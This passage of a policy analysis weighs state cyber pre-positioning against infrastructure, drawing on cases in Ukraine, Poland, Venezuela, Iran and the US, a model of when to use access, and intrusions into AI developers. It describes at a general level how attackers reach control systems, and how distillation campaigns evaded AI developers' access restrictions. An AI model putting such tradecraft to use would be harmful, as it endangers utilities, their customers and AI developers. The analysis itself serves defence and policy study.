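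Sandworm's attack in October 2022 most resembles what American agencies fear from Volt Typhoon. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, reconstructed it for the security company Mandiant. The hackers were in the victim's network by June. They got to the substation controls through a server that ran virtual machines, the same kind of server that Volt Typhoon reached at the unnamed American water organisation. There they loaded a file as if it were a CD, and the system ran it automatically. The hackers lived off the land in the operational technology by using the file to start one of the control software's own tools, which sent commands, probably to open the breakers.

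One of the hackers' scripts was dated 23 September, and they used it on 10 October. Proska and colleagues think the hackers may have been waiting for a particular moment, because the attack coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes, including on the victim's city, but they say they lack the evidence to connect the attack to the strikes. If the hackers were waiting, they had a finished tool for about two and a half weeks before using it, after a few months of preparation.

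Two days later Sandworm erased the victim's office computers but not the control system, even though the hackers had earlier tried to hide their traces there. Proska and colleagues suggest that different teams may have failed to coordinate.

### A satellite network and a telephone carrier

Russia's best-timed attack came as its invasion of Ukraine was starting. The target was Viasat, an American company whose KA-SAT satellite network provided internet access across Europe. Malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine began to disrupt the service at about 03:02 UTC on 24 February 2022, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). American officials later blamed Russia's military. TechTarget's *Viasat confirms cyber attack on Ukraine customers* reported that several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine and that Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems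 to distributors. Five weeks after the attack, Viasat was still ready to send more.

*Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, by Steinbrecher, cites a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official said the attack had caused a "huge loss in communications" at the outset of the war. This account doesn't show how much the attack hampered Ukrainian troops, who had other ways to communicate. The case is good evidence that a state can time an attack to the start of a war, but not that it can keep access in reserve for years, because it is unclear how long the hackers had been in the network.

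Hackers had been inside Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telephone carrier, since at least May 2023 and had probably had full access since November, according to Illia Vitiuk, the head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service (Balmforth, 2024, *Russian hackers were inside Ukraine telecoms giant for months*). At about five in the morning on 12 December, they began wiping thousands of virtual servers and computers. About 24 million users lost service. Cash machines that relied on Kyivstar stopped working, and air-raid sirens malfunctioned in some regions. The carrier had restored everything by 20 December.

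The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) says the hackers had hoped to prolong the outage by striking several times in a row. Other carriers' networks might then have failed under the extra load. The SSU says it helped fend off the later attempts. Vitiuk said the military was not badly affected because it used different systems.

Vitiuk couldn't explain why the hackers chose that date, and joked that "some colonel wanted to become a general". Ukraine's president was in Washington that day asking for aid, but Russia did not launch a major missile strike while people were cut off. By attacking, the hackers also gave up access that could have let them locate phones and intercept text messages. China would have a similar reason not to shut down the American carriers that Salt Typhoon entered. But Russia attacked despite losing that access, so carriers can't count on a hacker's interest in spying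 to protect their service.

### Two heat plants in Poland

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked Polish energy companies. Poland was not at war, but the case allows an unusually direct comparison between long and short preparation.

One target was a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national response team, traces suspicious activity there back to March. Someone explored the network, focusing on machines with "scada" in their names, a common label for industrial control systems. In July the intruder copied the password database from a domain controller, and then the activity stopped. Late in the year an intruder stole more passwords and tried to spread a wiper, but the plant's security software blocked it.

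CERT Polska thinks the pattern suggests that the same hackers were responsible for both periods, but it could not fully confirm this. If so, the hackers behaved at this plant much as Volt Typhoon does in American networks, and then attempted sabotage. That makes the American agencies' interpretation of such behaviour more plausible, but one case isn't enough to establish how often it leads to sabotage.

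The other plant is smaller and heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) shows that the hackers needed only about eleven days. They broke into a wind farm's firewall and from there entered a private mobile data network that grid operators use. There they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. They stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment, and locked the staff out of the controllers with a new password. The staff reset the controllers and loaded backups while the hackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

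The plant at first blamed a contractor doing maintenance. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router had kept its logs through a factory reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The same article says that Russia's Federal Security Service was formally blamed in July 2026 for the attacks disclosed earlier, but that CERT Polska did not attribute this one.

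The hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms on the same day, destroying equipment that grid operators use to monitor and control the sites. The farms kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped.

### American practice

The United States has also made preparations. In 2016 The New York Times described Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and a war began. Washington had shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement. In June 2019 the Times reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware in Russia's grid, a claim President Trump denied. Both reports relied largely on unnamed officials. There is no public evidence that either effort led to an attack. The reports support the view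 that governments prepare such attacks without having decided to carry them out, but they don't show whether the attacks would have worked.

American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and parts of the city lost power. Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have". SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* recounts that unnamed officials told The New York Times that a cyber attack had caused the blackout and that hackers had also disrupted air defence radars. By this account, most residents who lost power got it back within minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was staying were without it for three days. Goodin (2026), in *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, did not think this was enough to establish that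 a cyber attack caused the blackout.

He was right to hesitate, because someone also fired on the substations. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm in wars, located two that Venezuela's power company said were severely damaged in an attack. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) reports that experts who watched videos of the damage said the damage alone could explain the outages. The Pentagon had not confirmed that a cyber attack caused them. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, thought hackers might have cut the power briefly so that more missiles would get through. He also said it takes months to learn what such a system does and whether hackers can get into it. If he is right, the United States probably prepared some access in advance, but the blackout is poor evidence of how well that access worked.

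Venezuela's grid was also in poor condition. When much of the country lost power in 2019, Maduro blamed an American cyber attack, but most experts blamed decaying infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*. An attack that succeeds there might not succeed against a grid with spare capacity.

The role of hackers in the war with Iran is better established. The United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February 2026. Two days later, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a press conference that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks" (The Record, *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*). He did not explain what Cyber Command had done (Breaking Defense, 2026).

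The evidence that Israel had prepared its access years earlier comes from unnamed Financial Times sources, whose account Uren (2026) summarises in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*. By their account, Israel was watching nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and had deeply penetrated its mobile phone networks. This helped to confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be at a meeting, where an air strike killed him. Hackers also disrupted phone service near his compound so that nobody could warn his guards.

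The Israelis used the cameras mostly for espionage and had been using them all along, so they would probably have noticed quickly if they lost access. A group that signs in twice a year might not find out that its password has stopped working until the first day of a war.

Iran shut down the internet nationwide about four hours into the bombing. Uren doubts that the hacking was the only reason, since the government often does this to suppress dissent. But he thinks a successful cyber campaign makes such drastic measures more likely, which limits how long the campaign stays useful. The Financial Times' Israeli sources said the cameras also became less useful once people fled to bunkers and stopped following their usual routines. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* finds evidence in Venezuela and Ukraine that cyber attacks matter most at the start of a campaign, but it was written in the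 war's first days and left open whether Iran would fit this pattern.

### Attacks that needed little preparation

Hackers linked to Iran responded with much simpler attacks on American infrastructure. Since at least March 2026, they have disrupted the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves, according to FBI, CISA and others' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Many of these computers were reachable from the internet, and the hackers connected to them with the manufacturers' own programming software, so they didn't have to break into an office network first.

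The attacks spread in July. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July and that utilities in at least 12 states were affected. CISA counted more than 100 exposed water and wastewater systems that hackers had targeted that month, most often through controllers connected to a cellular modem. CISA judged that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that some utilities still had to run equipment by hand or tell residents to boil their water, and that the attribution of the July wave to Iran is uncertain.

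In some of these attacks, the hackers disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, which let equipment enter an unsafe state without warning the operators. They also copied the controllers' program files before changing them, so they did some preparation. The FBI lists internet addresses the group had used since January 2025, but the agencies don't report that it kept access to any victim for that long.

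In Britain, newspapers reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant for four days in July. The government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but said that the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* attributes to the newspapers both the claim that hackers caused the shutdown and the claim that they were linked to Iran. Cyber Daily's *Powerless* (2026) noted in late August that it was still unclear exactly what had happened. Nobody can say whether the hackers needed long-held access without knowing how they got in.

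The American water attacks clearly didn't need access held in reserve. Iran's hackers caused trouble in scattered towns with much less work, so Volt Typhoon's nine months in Littleton are harder to explain if that was its only aim. Attacks may also be getting easier. Segal and Ferren mention a CISA warning in August about a script, written with AI, for targeting such controllers.

But a group that relies on exposed controllers can attack only what is exposed at the time, so it can't choose a specific target such as a port that is loading ammunition. It may also find fewer targets each time, because after July CISA urged utilities to take their controllers off the internet. Long-held access, if it still works, is more useful for reaching a particular, better-defended target at a particular time.

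### Timing, reliability and duration

The table lists the Russian and suspected Russian cases. It leaves out the American and Israeli operations because nobody has published when they gained access.

| Target | Access gained | Attack | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian power distributors | Probably by mid-2015 | 23 December 2015 | 225,000 customers lost power | 1 to 6 hours |
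| Kyiv's power supply | Unclear | December 2016 | Part of the city lost power | About an hour |
| Viasat | Unclear | 24 February 2022 | Thousands in Ukraine lost internet access, as did others in Europe | Weeks for some |
| Ukrainian power company | By February 2022 | Planned for 8 April 2022 | Largely or wholly prevented | Not applicable |
| Ukrainian substations | By June 2022 | 10 October 2022 | Unplanned outage | Not published |
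| Kyivstar | By May 2023 | 12 December 2023 | 24 million users lost service | 8 days |
| Large Polish heat plant | Possibly March 2025 | 29 December 2025 | Wiper blocked | Not applicable |
| Small Polish heat plant | 18 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | Turbine stopped, no customers affected | Short outage |

Where the dates of both entry and attack are available, the hackers attacked between eleven days and about nine months after they got in. There is no public precedent for sabotage through a foothold as old as the five-year ones in American networks, though such a foothold may still work.

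Attackers can time a cyberattack to coincide with military action, but they don't do so routinely. The Viasat attack coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the October 2022 attack on Ukraine's power grid coincided with missile strikes. Kyivstar's attackers missed the chance to combine their attack with any other operation.

The failures are informative because they came late. At the large Polish plant, intruders may have worked for months before security software stopped them at the final step, when they had to run a destructive program. In October 2022, by contrast, Sandworm cut power using the control system's own tool. Volt Typhoon also avoids malware, which may improve its chances at the final step. Intruders can also be discovered for reasons unrelated to the victim. Vitiuk revealed that Ukraine had caught Sandworm in another telephone carrier because his agency was inside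 Russian systems at the time.

Hackers who control equipment by logging in remotely also need a working connection when they are ordered to attack. A utility that disconnects from the internet at the start of a crisis, as Iran did nationwide, would shut them out unless they had already installed malware that could act on its own.

Most of the effects were short. Power returned within hours where staff could close breakers by hand. Kyivstar took eight days to recover because the hackers had erased its systems, and replacing modems took longer because someone had to deliver each one. This fits the American intelligence agencies' forecast that disruption in a Taiwan conflict would be recoverable. But no case in the table involves hundreds of utilities failing in the same week and competing for the same repair crews and spare parts.

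A few hours of disruption can be enough if soldiers are ready to use them, as they were in Caracas and Tehran. But a port losing power for an afternoon might barely delay American forces on their way to Taiwan, since a cargo ship needs more than a week to get from California to Guam. To cause a serious delay, China would have to destroy equipment or keep attacking, and Ukraine's experience suggests that a second attack is harder because defenders are already looking for it.

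These cases are a biased sample. An attack that cuts off 24 million people makes the news, and governments like to announce the attacks they stop. Unused access usually stays secret, whether it would have worked or had stopped working years ago. In a rare exception, the 2015 investigation found that besides the three distributors, hackers had entered three other Ukrainian organisations without disrupting their operations, according to Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT confirms cyber intrusions behind Ukraine power outages*. Some attacks also go unrecognised, as the one on the smaller Polish plant nearly did.

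The bias makes it impossible to calculate a success rate from the table. Six of the eight attacks had some effect, but hackers may have lost their access to many other networks before they tried to use it. A government deciding whether to strike now or wait would need to know how often that happens.

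## When it pays a state to wait

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a short formula for choosing between striking now and waiting. It considers a state with access to a rival's computers. Each year the state can use this access, and probably lose it, or save it for a year when more is at stake. It may also lose the access while it waits.

### The formula

The model uses these quantities:

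- **s**, the stakes, is what the state would gain by using its access this year. The state knows this year's stakes, but for later years it knows only how likely each value is.
- **T** is the threshold. The state uses its access in any year when s is at least T. The chance of such a year is **p**, and the average gain in one is **G**.
- **P**, persistence, is the chance that access still works next year if the state leaves it alone.
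- **S**, stealth, is the chance that access still works next year if the state uses it. This differs from the everyday meaning: an intruder may hide perfectly for years and still have a stealth near zero, because the first blackout would give everything away.
- **w** is the discount factor. If w is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.

**V** is the value of the access to the state, counting all its possible future uses.

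The first step is to write down what can happen in a year. With probability p, the stakes reach the threshold. The state then gains G on average and has a chance S of starting the next year with its access intact, which is worth wV today. Otherwise it waits, gains nothing and keeps the access with probability P. So:

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The second step is to collect the terms that contain V on one side and divide:

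V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

The state then picks the threshold that makes V largest. A high threshold means bigger gains (G) but fewer chances to collect them (p).

### Three kinds of access

In the simplest example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, so they are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. The discount factor is 0.9.

A state might have access with a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.1. If it uses the access at once, whatever the stakes, p is 1 and G is 3.5, so V is 3.5 / 0.91, or 3.85. If it waits for a roll of at least 4, p is 0.5 and G is 5, so V is 2.5 / 0.55, or 4.55. The table gives V at every threshold for this access and two other kinds, with the best choice in bold.

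| Threshold | Lasts if unused, rarely survives use (P = 0.9, S = 0.1) | Soon lost either way (P = 0.3, S = 0.1) | Lasts and usually survives use (P = 0.9, S = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | **3.85** | 12.50 |
| 2 | 4.22 | 3.79 | **12.58** |
| 3 | 4.48 | 3.53 | 12.00 |
| 4 | **4.55** | 3.05 | 10.64 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 2.32 | 8.33 |
| 6 | 3.23 | 1.32 | 4.88 |

Using the access reduces its future value by w(P − S)V, so the state should act only when the stakes are at least that high. In the first column the loss is about 3.3, so the state waits for a roll of 4 or higher. In the second it is 0.7, so the state acts on any roll. In the third it is 1.1, so the state waits only if the roll is 1.

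The first column resembles hidden access to a utility's pumps, which may last for years but probably won't survive the investigation after an outage. Waiting is better in this case, though it adds only about 18% to the value. The second column resembles a flaw that the manufacturer is about to patch, which a state should use before the patch arrives. Quiet spying belongs in the third column because copying a file seldom alerts anyone.

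Access that survives use is also worth nearly three times as much as the first kind, which matters to an intruder who could either spy or sabotage. Suppose a state is spying through access like that in the third column, and sabotage would cut its chance of keeping that access from 0.8 to 0.1. By sabotaging, the state would give up 0.9 × 0.7 × 12.58, or about 8 points of future spying, which is more than the highest roll of the die. This supports the earlier argument that China might prefer to keep listening through American telephone carriers rather than shut them down.

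In international politics, a few events matter far more than all the others, so Axelrod and Iliev replace the numbers on the die with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the access in the first column, the state should now wait for one of the top two faces instead of the top three.

A state can also wait too long. Suppose it saves its access for a war that has a 5% chance of starting in any year. Even with a persistence of 0.9, the access has only about a one-in-three chance of still working when the war comes. Such a state has to hold many footholds or keep replacing them, and Volt Typhoon seems to do both.

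Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when little is at stake, since an attacker may be waiting. The warning is fair, but years without sabotage could also mean that the intruders were only spying or had already lost their access.

### Four real cases

"Timing of Cyber Conflict" applies its model to Stuxnet, the malware that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet's persistence was probably low, according to the paper, because it relied on four zero-days, any of which somebody might have found and patched. Its stealth was fairly high, because it damaged centrifuges in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing wrong, and it went undetected for 17 months. Delaying Iran's nuclear programme also mattered most before Iran could build a weapon. These factors all favoured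 using Stuxnet early, as the attackers apparently did.

Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had little stealth. It reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed quickly and finished cleaning up within four days. Under the model, it makes sense to use such access only when the stakes are high, and the authors presume that they were, because Iran wanted to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet. They suggest that the hackers behind China's everyday industrial espionage expected either to lose their access soon or to keep it despite using it.

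These three cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Nobody measured persistence, stealth or stakes beforehand, and the estimates rest partly on what the attackers did. Because all three quantities can be adjusted, the model can make almost any date look sensible.

The fourth case differs because Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the state acted too soon. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, stopped selling these metals. Japan released the captain within three days, then joined the United States and others in investing in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China used up its threat over a fairly small dispute, when it could have kept it for years. They seem to have underestimated how reusable the threat was, since China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025,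 during its trade conflict with the United States.

If experts can misjudge stealth in a case that played out in public, a state that employs hackers will find stealth even harder to judge. As a benchmark for persistence, the paper notes that over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. That figure covers only how long a flaw stays secret, and access to a network can also end because a utility replaces its firewall. The evidence on how long Volt Typhoon's footholds last is too patchy to supply a figure.

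### What the model leaves out

Each roll of the die is independent, so high stakes this year do not help predict the stakes next year. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful over very short periods, and crises unfold over such periods. A government that has decided to invade in ten days knows that the stakes are about to rise and will wait even if today's stakes exceed its threshold.

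A waiting state's opponent may also see the crisis coming and start hunting for intruders or disconnecting networks from the internet. Persistence would then fall just as the stakes rise, but in the model it stays constant. A state that fears this has a reason to strike before the fighting starts. American intelligence analysts suggested in 2025 that Beijing might do so.

The model also has no defender who makes decisions. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game that does. An attacker and a defender can each take over a system at any moment by spending resources, and neither sees when the other last did so. Both want to hold the system for as much of the time as possible while spending little. If each move takes far fewer resources for the defender than for the attacker, the defender can move so often that the attacker does best to give up. An attacker who learns a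 fixed schedule can take the system back straight after each reset, so random intervals work better for the defender.

For a utility, this means making it easy to change passwords and rebuild servers, and doing both at irregular times. But the attacker in *FlipIt* benefits from every hour in control, as a spy might. A saboteur needs control only on the day of the attack, so a utility's most useful reset may be the one it carries out as a crisis begins.

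Axelrod and Iliev's model includes no penalty for waiting, but renewing passwords takes work and risks discovery. If the state lost half a point for each year it held the access in the first column, the best threshold would fall from 4 to 3.

The model also leaves out a second attacker. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) studies two players who may find the same software flaw. In each round, a player who knows of the flaw can attack with it, patch it or keep it for later. A victim who detects an attack can learn of the flaw from it and use the same method against others. The paper also discusses an earlier model by Schramm in which waiting lowers a player's chance of winning. That model assumes each side knows whether and when the other found the flaw, but governments rarely know this.

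Volt Typhoon depends more on stolen passwords than on secret software flaws, so it may matter less to the group if a rival discovers the same flaws. But a clumsy ransomware gang in the same utility's network could prompt a clean-up that removes both intruders.

Wang, Welburn and Hausken (2020) combine some of these features in a two-period game. The attacker can use new zero-days at once or stockpile some for the second period, and the defender responds in both periods. Whether stockpiling is worthwhile depends partly on how fast the target grows in value, which would matter to a thief waiting to steal a better AI model.

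### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer argues that access that still works often doesn't give the state what it wanted. Hackers have to secretly misuse systems that other people designed and run. This forces them to trade off speed (the time from the start of an operation to its effect), intensity (how severe and widespread the effect is) and control over the system and the effect. Hackers who rush make mistakes. Entering more systems makes a victim more likely to notice, and precision takes months of study.

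His evidence is five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. Sandworm spent 31 months preparing the 2016 attack on Kyiv's power supply, with malware that could in theory have damaged equipment. But the hackers had missed that the control system read network addresses in reverse order, so many of their commands made no sense and the blackout was short. NotPetya, malware that Sandworm spread through updates to an accounting program in 2017, took only six months to prepare. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, but it also spread to 65 countries and hit Russia's state oil company. Sandworm limited the spread of its next attack, BadRabbit, which took twelve months to prepare and affected about 200 targets.

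This is a small sample from one conflict, and the same group carried out four of the five operations. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because Sandworm was skilled and had years to practise.

Maschmeyer also dates the start of the 2015 blackout operation to phishing emails in May 2014. Preparation therefore took 19 months, far longer than the six-month minimum that the American investigators inferred. The power companies had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout but did nothing about it. How long an intruder stays in a network can therefore depend as much on the victim's inaction as on the intruder's skill.

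This trade-off also applies to pre-positioning. The state does the slow work in advance so that the last step can be quick, but it then has to keep control while the victim replaces equipment and reorganises its network. Shutting down a particular port on a particular day requires both intensity and control. Maschmeyer expects such operations to proceed at a "glacial pace" and defenders to discover many of them before they can take effect.

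A state can partly compensate by holding more footholds. Suppose it has 200, each with a persistence of 0.9. If they fail independently, about 118 will still work after five years. The state can be confident of causing trouble somewhere, but its chance of still being inside any given port is only 59%. In practice, many footholds may fail together, because one public advisory can expose a method the hackers used everywhere. Access held in reserve therefore seems better suited to scattered disruption than to delaying a specific convoy.

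Maschmeyer concedes that nuclear-armed rivals who expect to fight each other, such as the United States and China, may find the gains worth the poor odds. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, similarly argues that states have held back so far and may take bigger risks when more is at stake. He adds that a single operation can give access to thousands of networks, as when Russian hackers reached 18,000 organisations through the software company SolarWinds. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that accepting more risk doesn't remove the trade-off, and that larger attacks are harder to control. NotPetya supports his point about control. SolarWinds is weaker evidence for either side because it was espionage, so the hackers didn't need to disable the networks at a chosen time.

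Neslony (2026), a former American military hacker, argues in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* that the trade-off between speed, intensity and control is a product of how the United States built its cyber forces, "not a law of physics". He says a few dozen people who can write and adapt tools during an operation already achieve all three together, and he wants to build their methods into AI agents that others can use. But his main example, finding a hostage within 30 minutes, is a much smaller task than blacking out a region, and he accepts that attacks on power grids take months or years to develop. He also favours pre-positioning, though he describes footholds in enemy networks as fragile and "often unusable when the mission window arrives".

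## What is known about intrusions into AI developers

Under the timing model, a state with long-lasting access to an AI developer might benefit from waiting to use it. It is unknown whether any state has such access. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading AI model, or reported finding a dormant foothold, like those Volt Typhoon kept in utilities, at a company that builds one. The publicly known incidents are smaller, and most have no proven link to a government.

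### Earlier cases

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work and copied details of how the company designed its technology. Two people familiar with the incident said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, The Star, 2024, reprinted from the New York Times). Executives told staff that April. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. OpenAI said it had also informed its board and fixed the underlying problem (Jackson, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024).

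The executives may have been right about the hacker, but it is unclear how they reached that conclusion. State hackers try hard to pass as someone else, and the FBI can compare a break-in with intelligence that companies don't have. Littleton's utility learned about its intruders from the FBI.

In May 2024 an outside source warned OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a group suspected of working from China, was emailing OpenAI employees. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users with a technical problem and attached a file that would have let them control the recipient's computer and copy data from it. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that the company's defences kept the emails out of corporate inboxes, but is less specific about what happened to those sent to employees' personal accounts. The attack, which failed according to public accounts, is the clearest public example of a suspected Chinese group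 trying to break into a leading AI developer.

An employee carried out the best-documented theft. From May 2022 until spring 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. Meanwhile, he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another. The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department did not list any model weights among them.

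A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026), but sanctions don't require proof that his colleagues worked for the Chinese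 government or that he meant to give it the secrets.

So the Ding case is poor evidence of state theft but better evidence of how slowly a company may notice an insider. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that Google detected the theft, but Ding had been uploading files for about a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer.

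Weights have also leaked without a break-in. The American research organisation RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a model among the best of its time leaked permanently. It cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, Meta to researchers and Mistral to early customers, so a single recipient could leak the weights through carelessness or by choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models to themselves.

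### What came to light in 2026

In June CrowdStrike (2026) reported that groups linked to China were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions into technology companies. The company said the groups were seeking AI capabilities that China could not build fast enough on its own. According to TechInformed, the figure covers the year to March 2026 and a broad industry that includes chip makers, software companies and IT consultancies. Because the figure is a share, it does not show how many intrusions there were or how many were related to AI.

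eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) describes AI capabilities only as "likely high-value targets" and names no AI developer among the victims. The hackers also used technology companies to reach those companies' customers, which could explain many of the break-ins without any interest in AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported CrowdStrike's finding that Chinese hackers had "maintained persistent access" to technology organisations in North America. This resembles Volt Typhoon's behaviour, but hackers also keep access for espionage, and the report does not place any of this access at a company that trains leading models.

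In October the security company Proofpoint described a different operation by a group it calls TA419 and links to China. In February the hackers had posed as a senior employee of Anthropic and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. Later they impersonated a former White House official. They approached fewer than ten people, all connected with AI policy, and tried to get their passwords or infect their computers. Proofpoint concluded that they wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not to steal technology (Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The hackers used Anthropic's name, but this was not an intrusion into an AI developer.

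In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this perhaps the most significant of several lapses at Anthropic that spring. Being able to use a model is very different from having its weights, because Anthropic can cut off an unwanted user but cannot recall a stolen copy. The essay does not connect the group with any government.

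In October researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which the company said exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside security researchers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

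As with a water utility's office network, the important question about Anthropic's business systems is whether an intruder could use them to reach something more sensitive, in this case the model weights. Cathedral's break-in suggests that a patient intruder could gain a first foothold without extraordinary effort, but it doesn't show whether they could then reach the weights. Unlike Cathedral, a state would have kept quiet about the break-in.

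The same month, on 9 October, an OpenAI engineer was under arrest, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. According to *OpenAI employee arrested* (TechSpot, 2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Neither this case nor Cathedral's is known to involve a state. If the accusation is true, whoever had the recordings might have learned when OpenAI expected to finish its next model, but would have needed another way to copy the model.

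### Distillation is not an intrusion

The largest known Chinese effort to acquire the abilities of American models did not require breaking into a developer's network. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024. It says they sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text). The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

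Training a model on another model's answers works best when those answers spell out the reasoning, because the new model can then learn the steps as well as the conclusion. American developers restrict access from China, so the companies bought access through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of middlemen known as transfer stations. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If an American developer blocked one route, their software switched to another, and they checked the answers for signs that the developer was deliberately making them worse.

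All of this breaks the developers' terms of use, but the model is answering customers as intended, and the weights stay on the developers' computers. A customer gets an imitation of the abilities it asked about and still has to pay for training. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once and can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

Distillation also leaves more evidence than a dormant foothold. It sends millions of requests through the developer's own servers, where the developer can look for accounts with implausibly heavy use, as the agencies recommend. An intruder who signs in twice a year to test a password may leave only a handful of log entries.

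RAND includes distillation among 38 ways of attacking a model's weights because its study covers imitation as well as theft. That is reasonable for a company deciding what to protect, but counting the six companies' distillation campaigns as hacking would make the record of state intrusions into AI developers look far longer than it is.

The advisory also says that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data taken between late 2024 and mid-2025 from a list of American models that includes GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first version of R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the dates still don't fit. The list should therefore be treated with care, though the error is hardly a reason to doubt that large-scale distillation took place.

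### How well developers protect their weights

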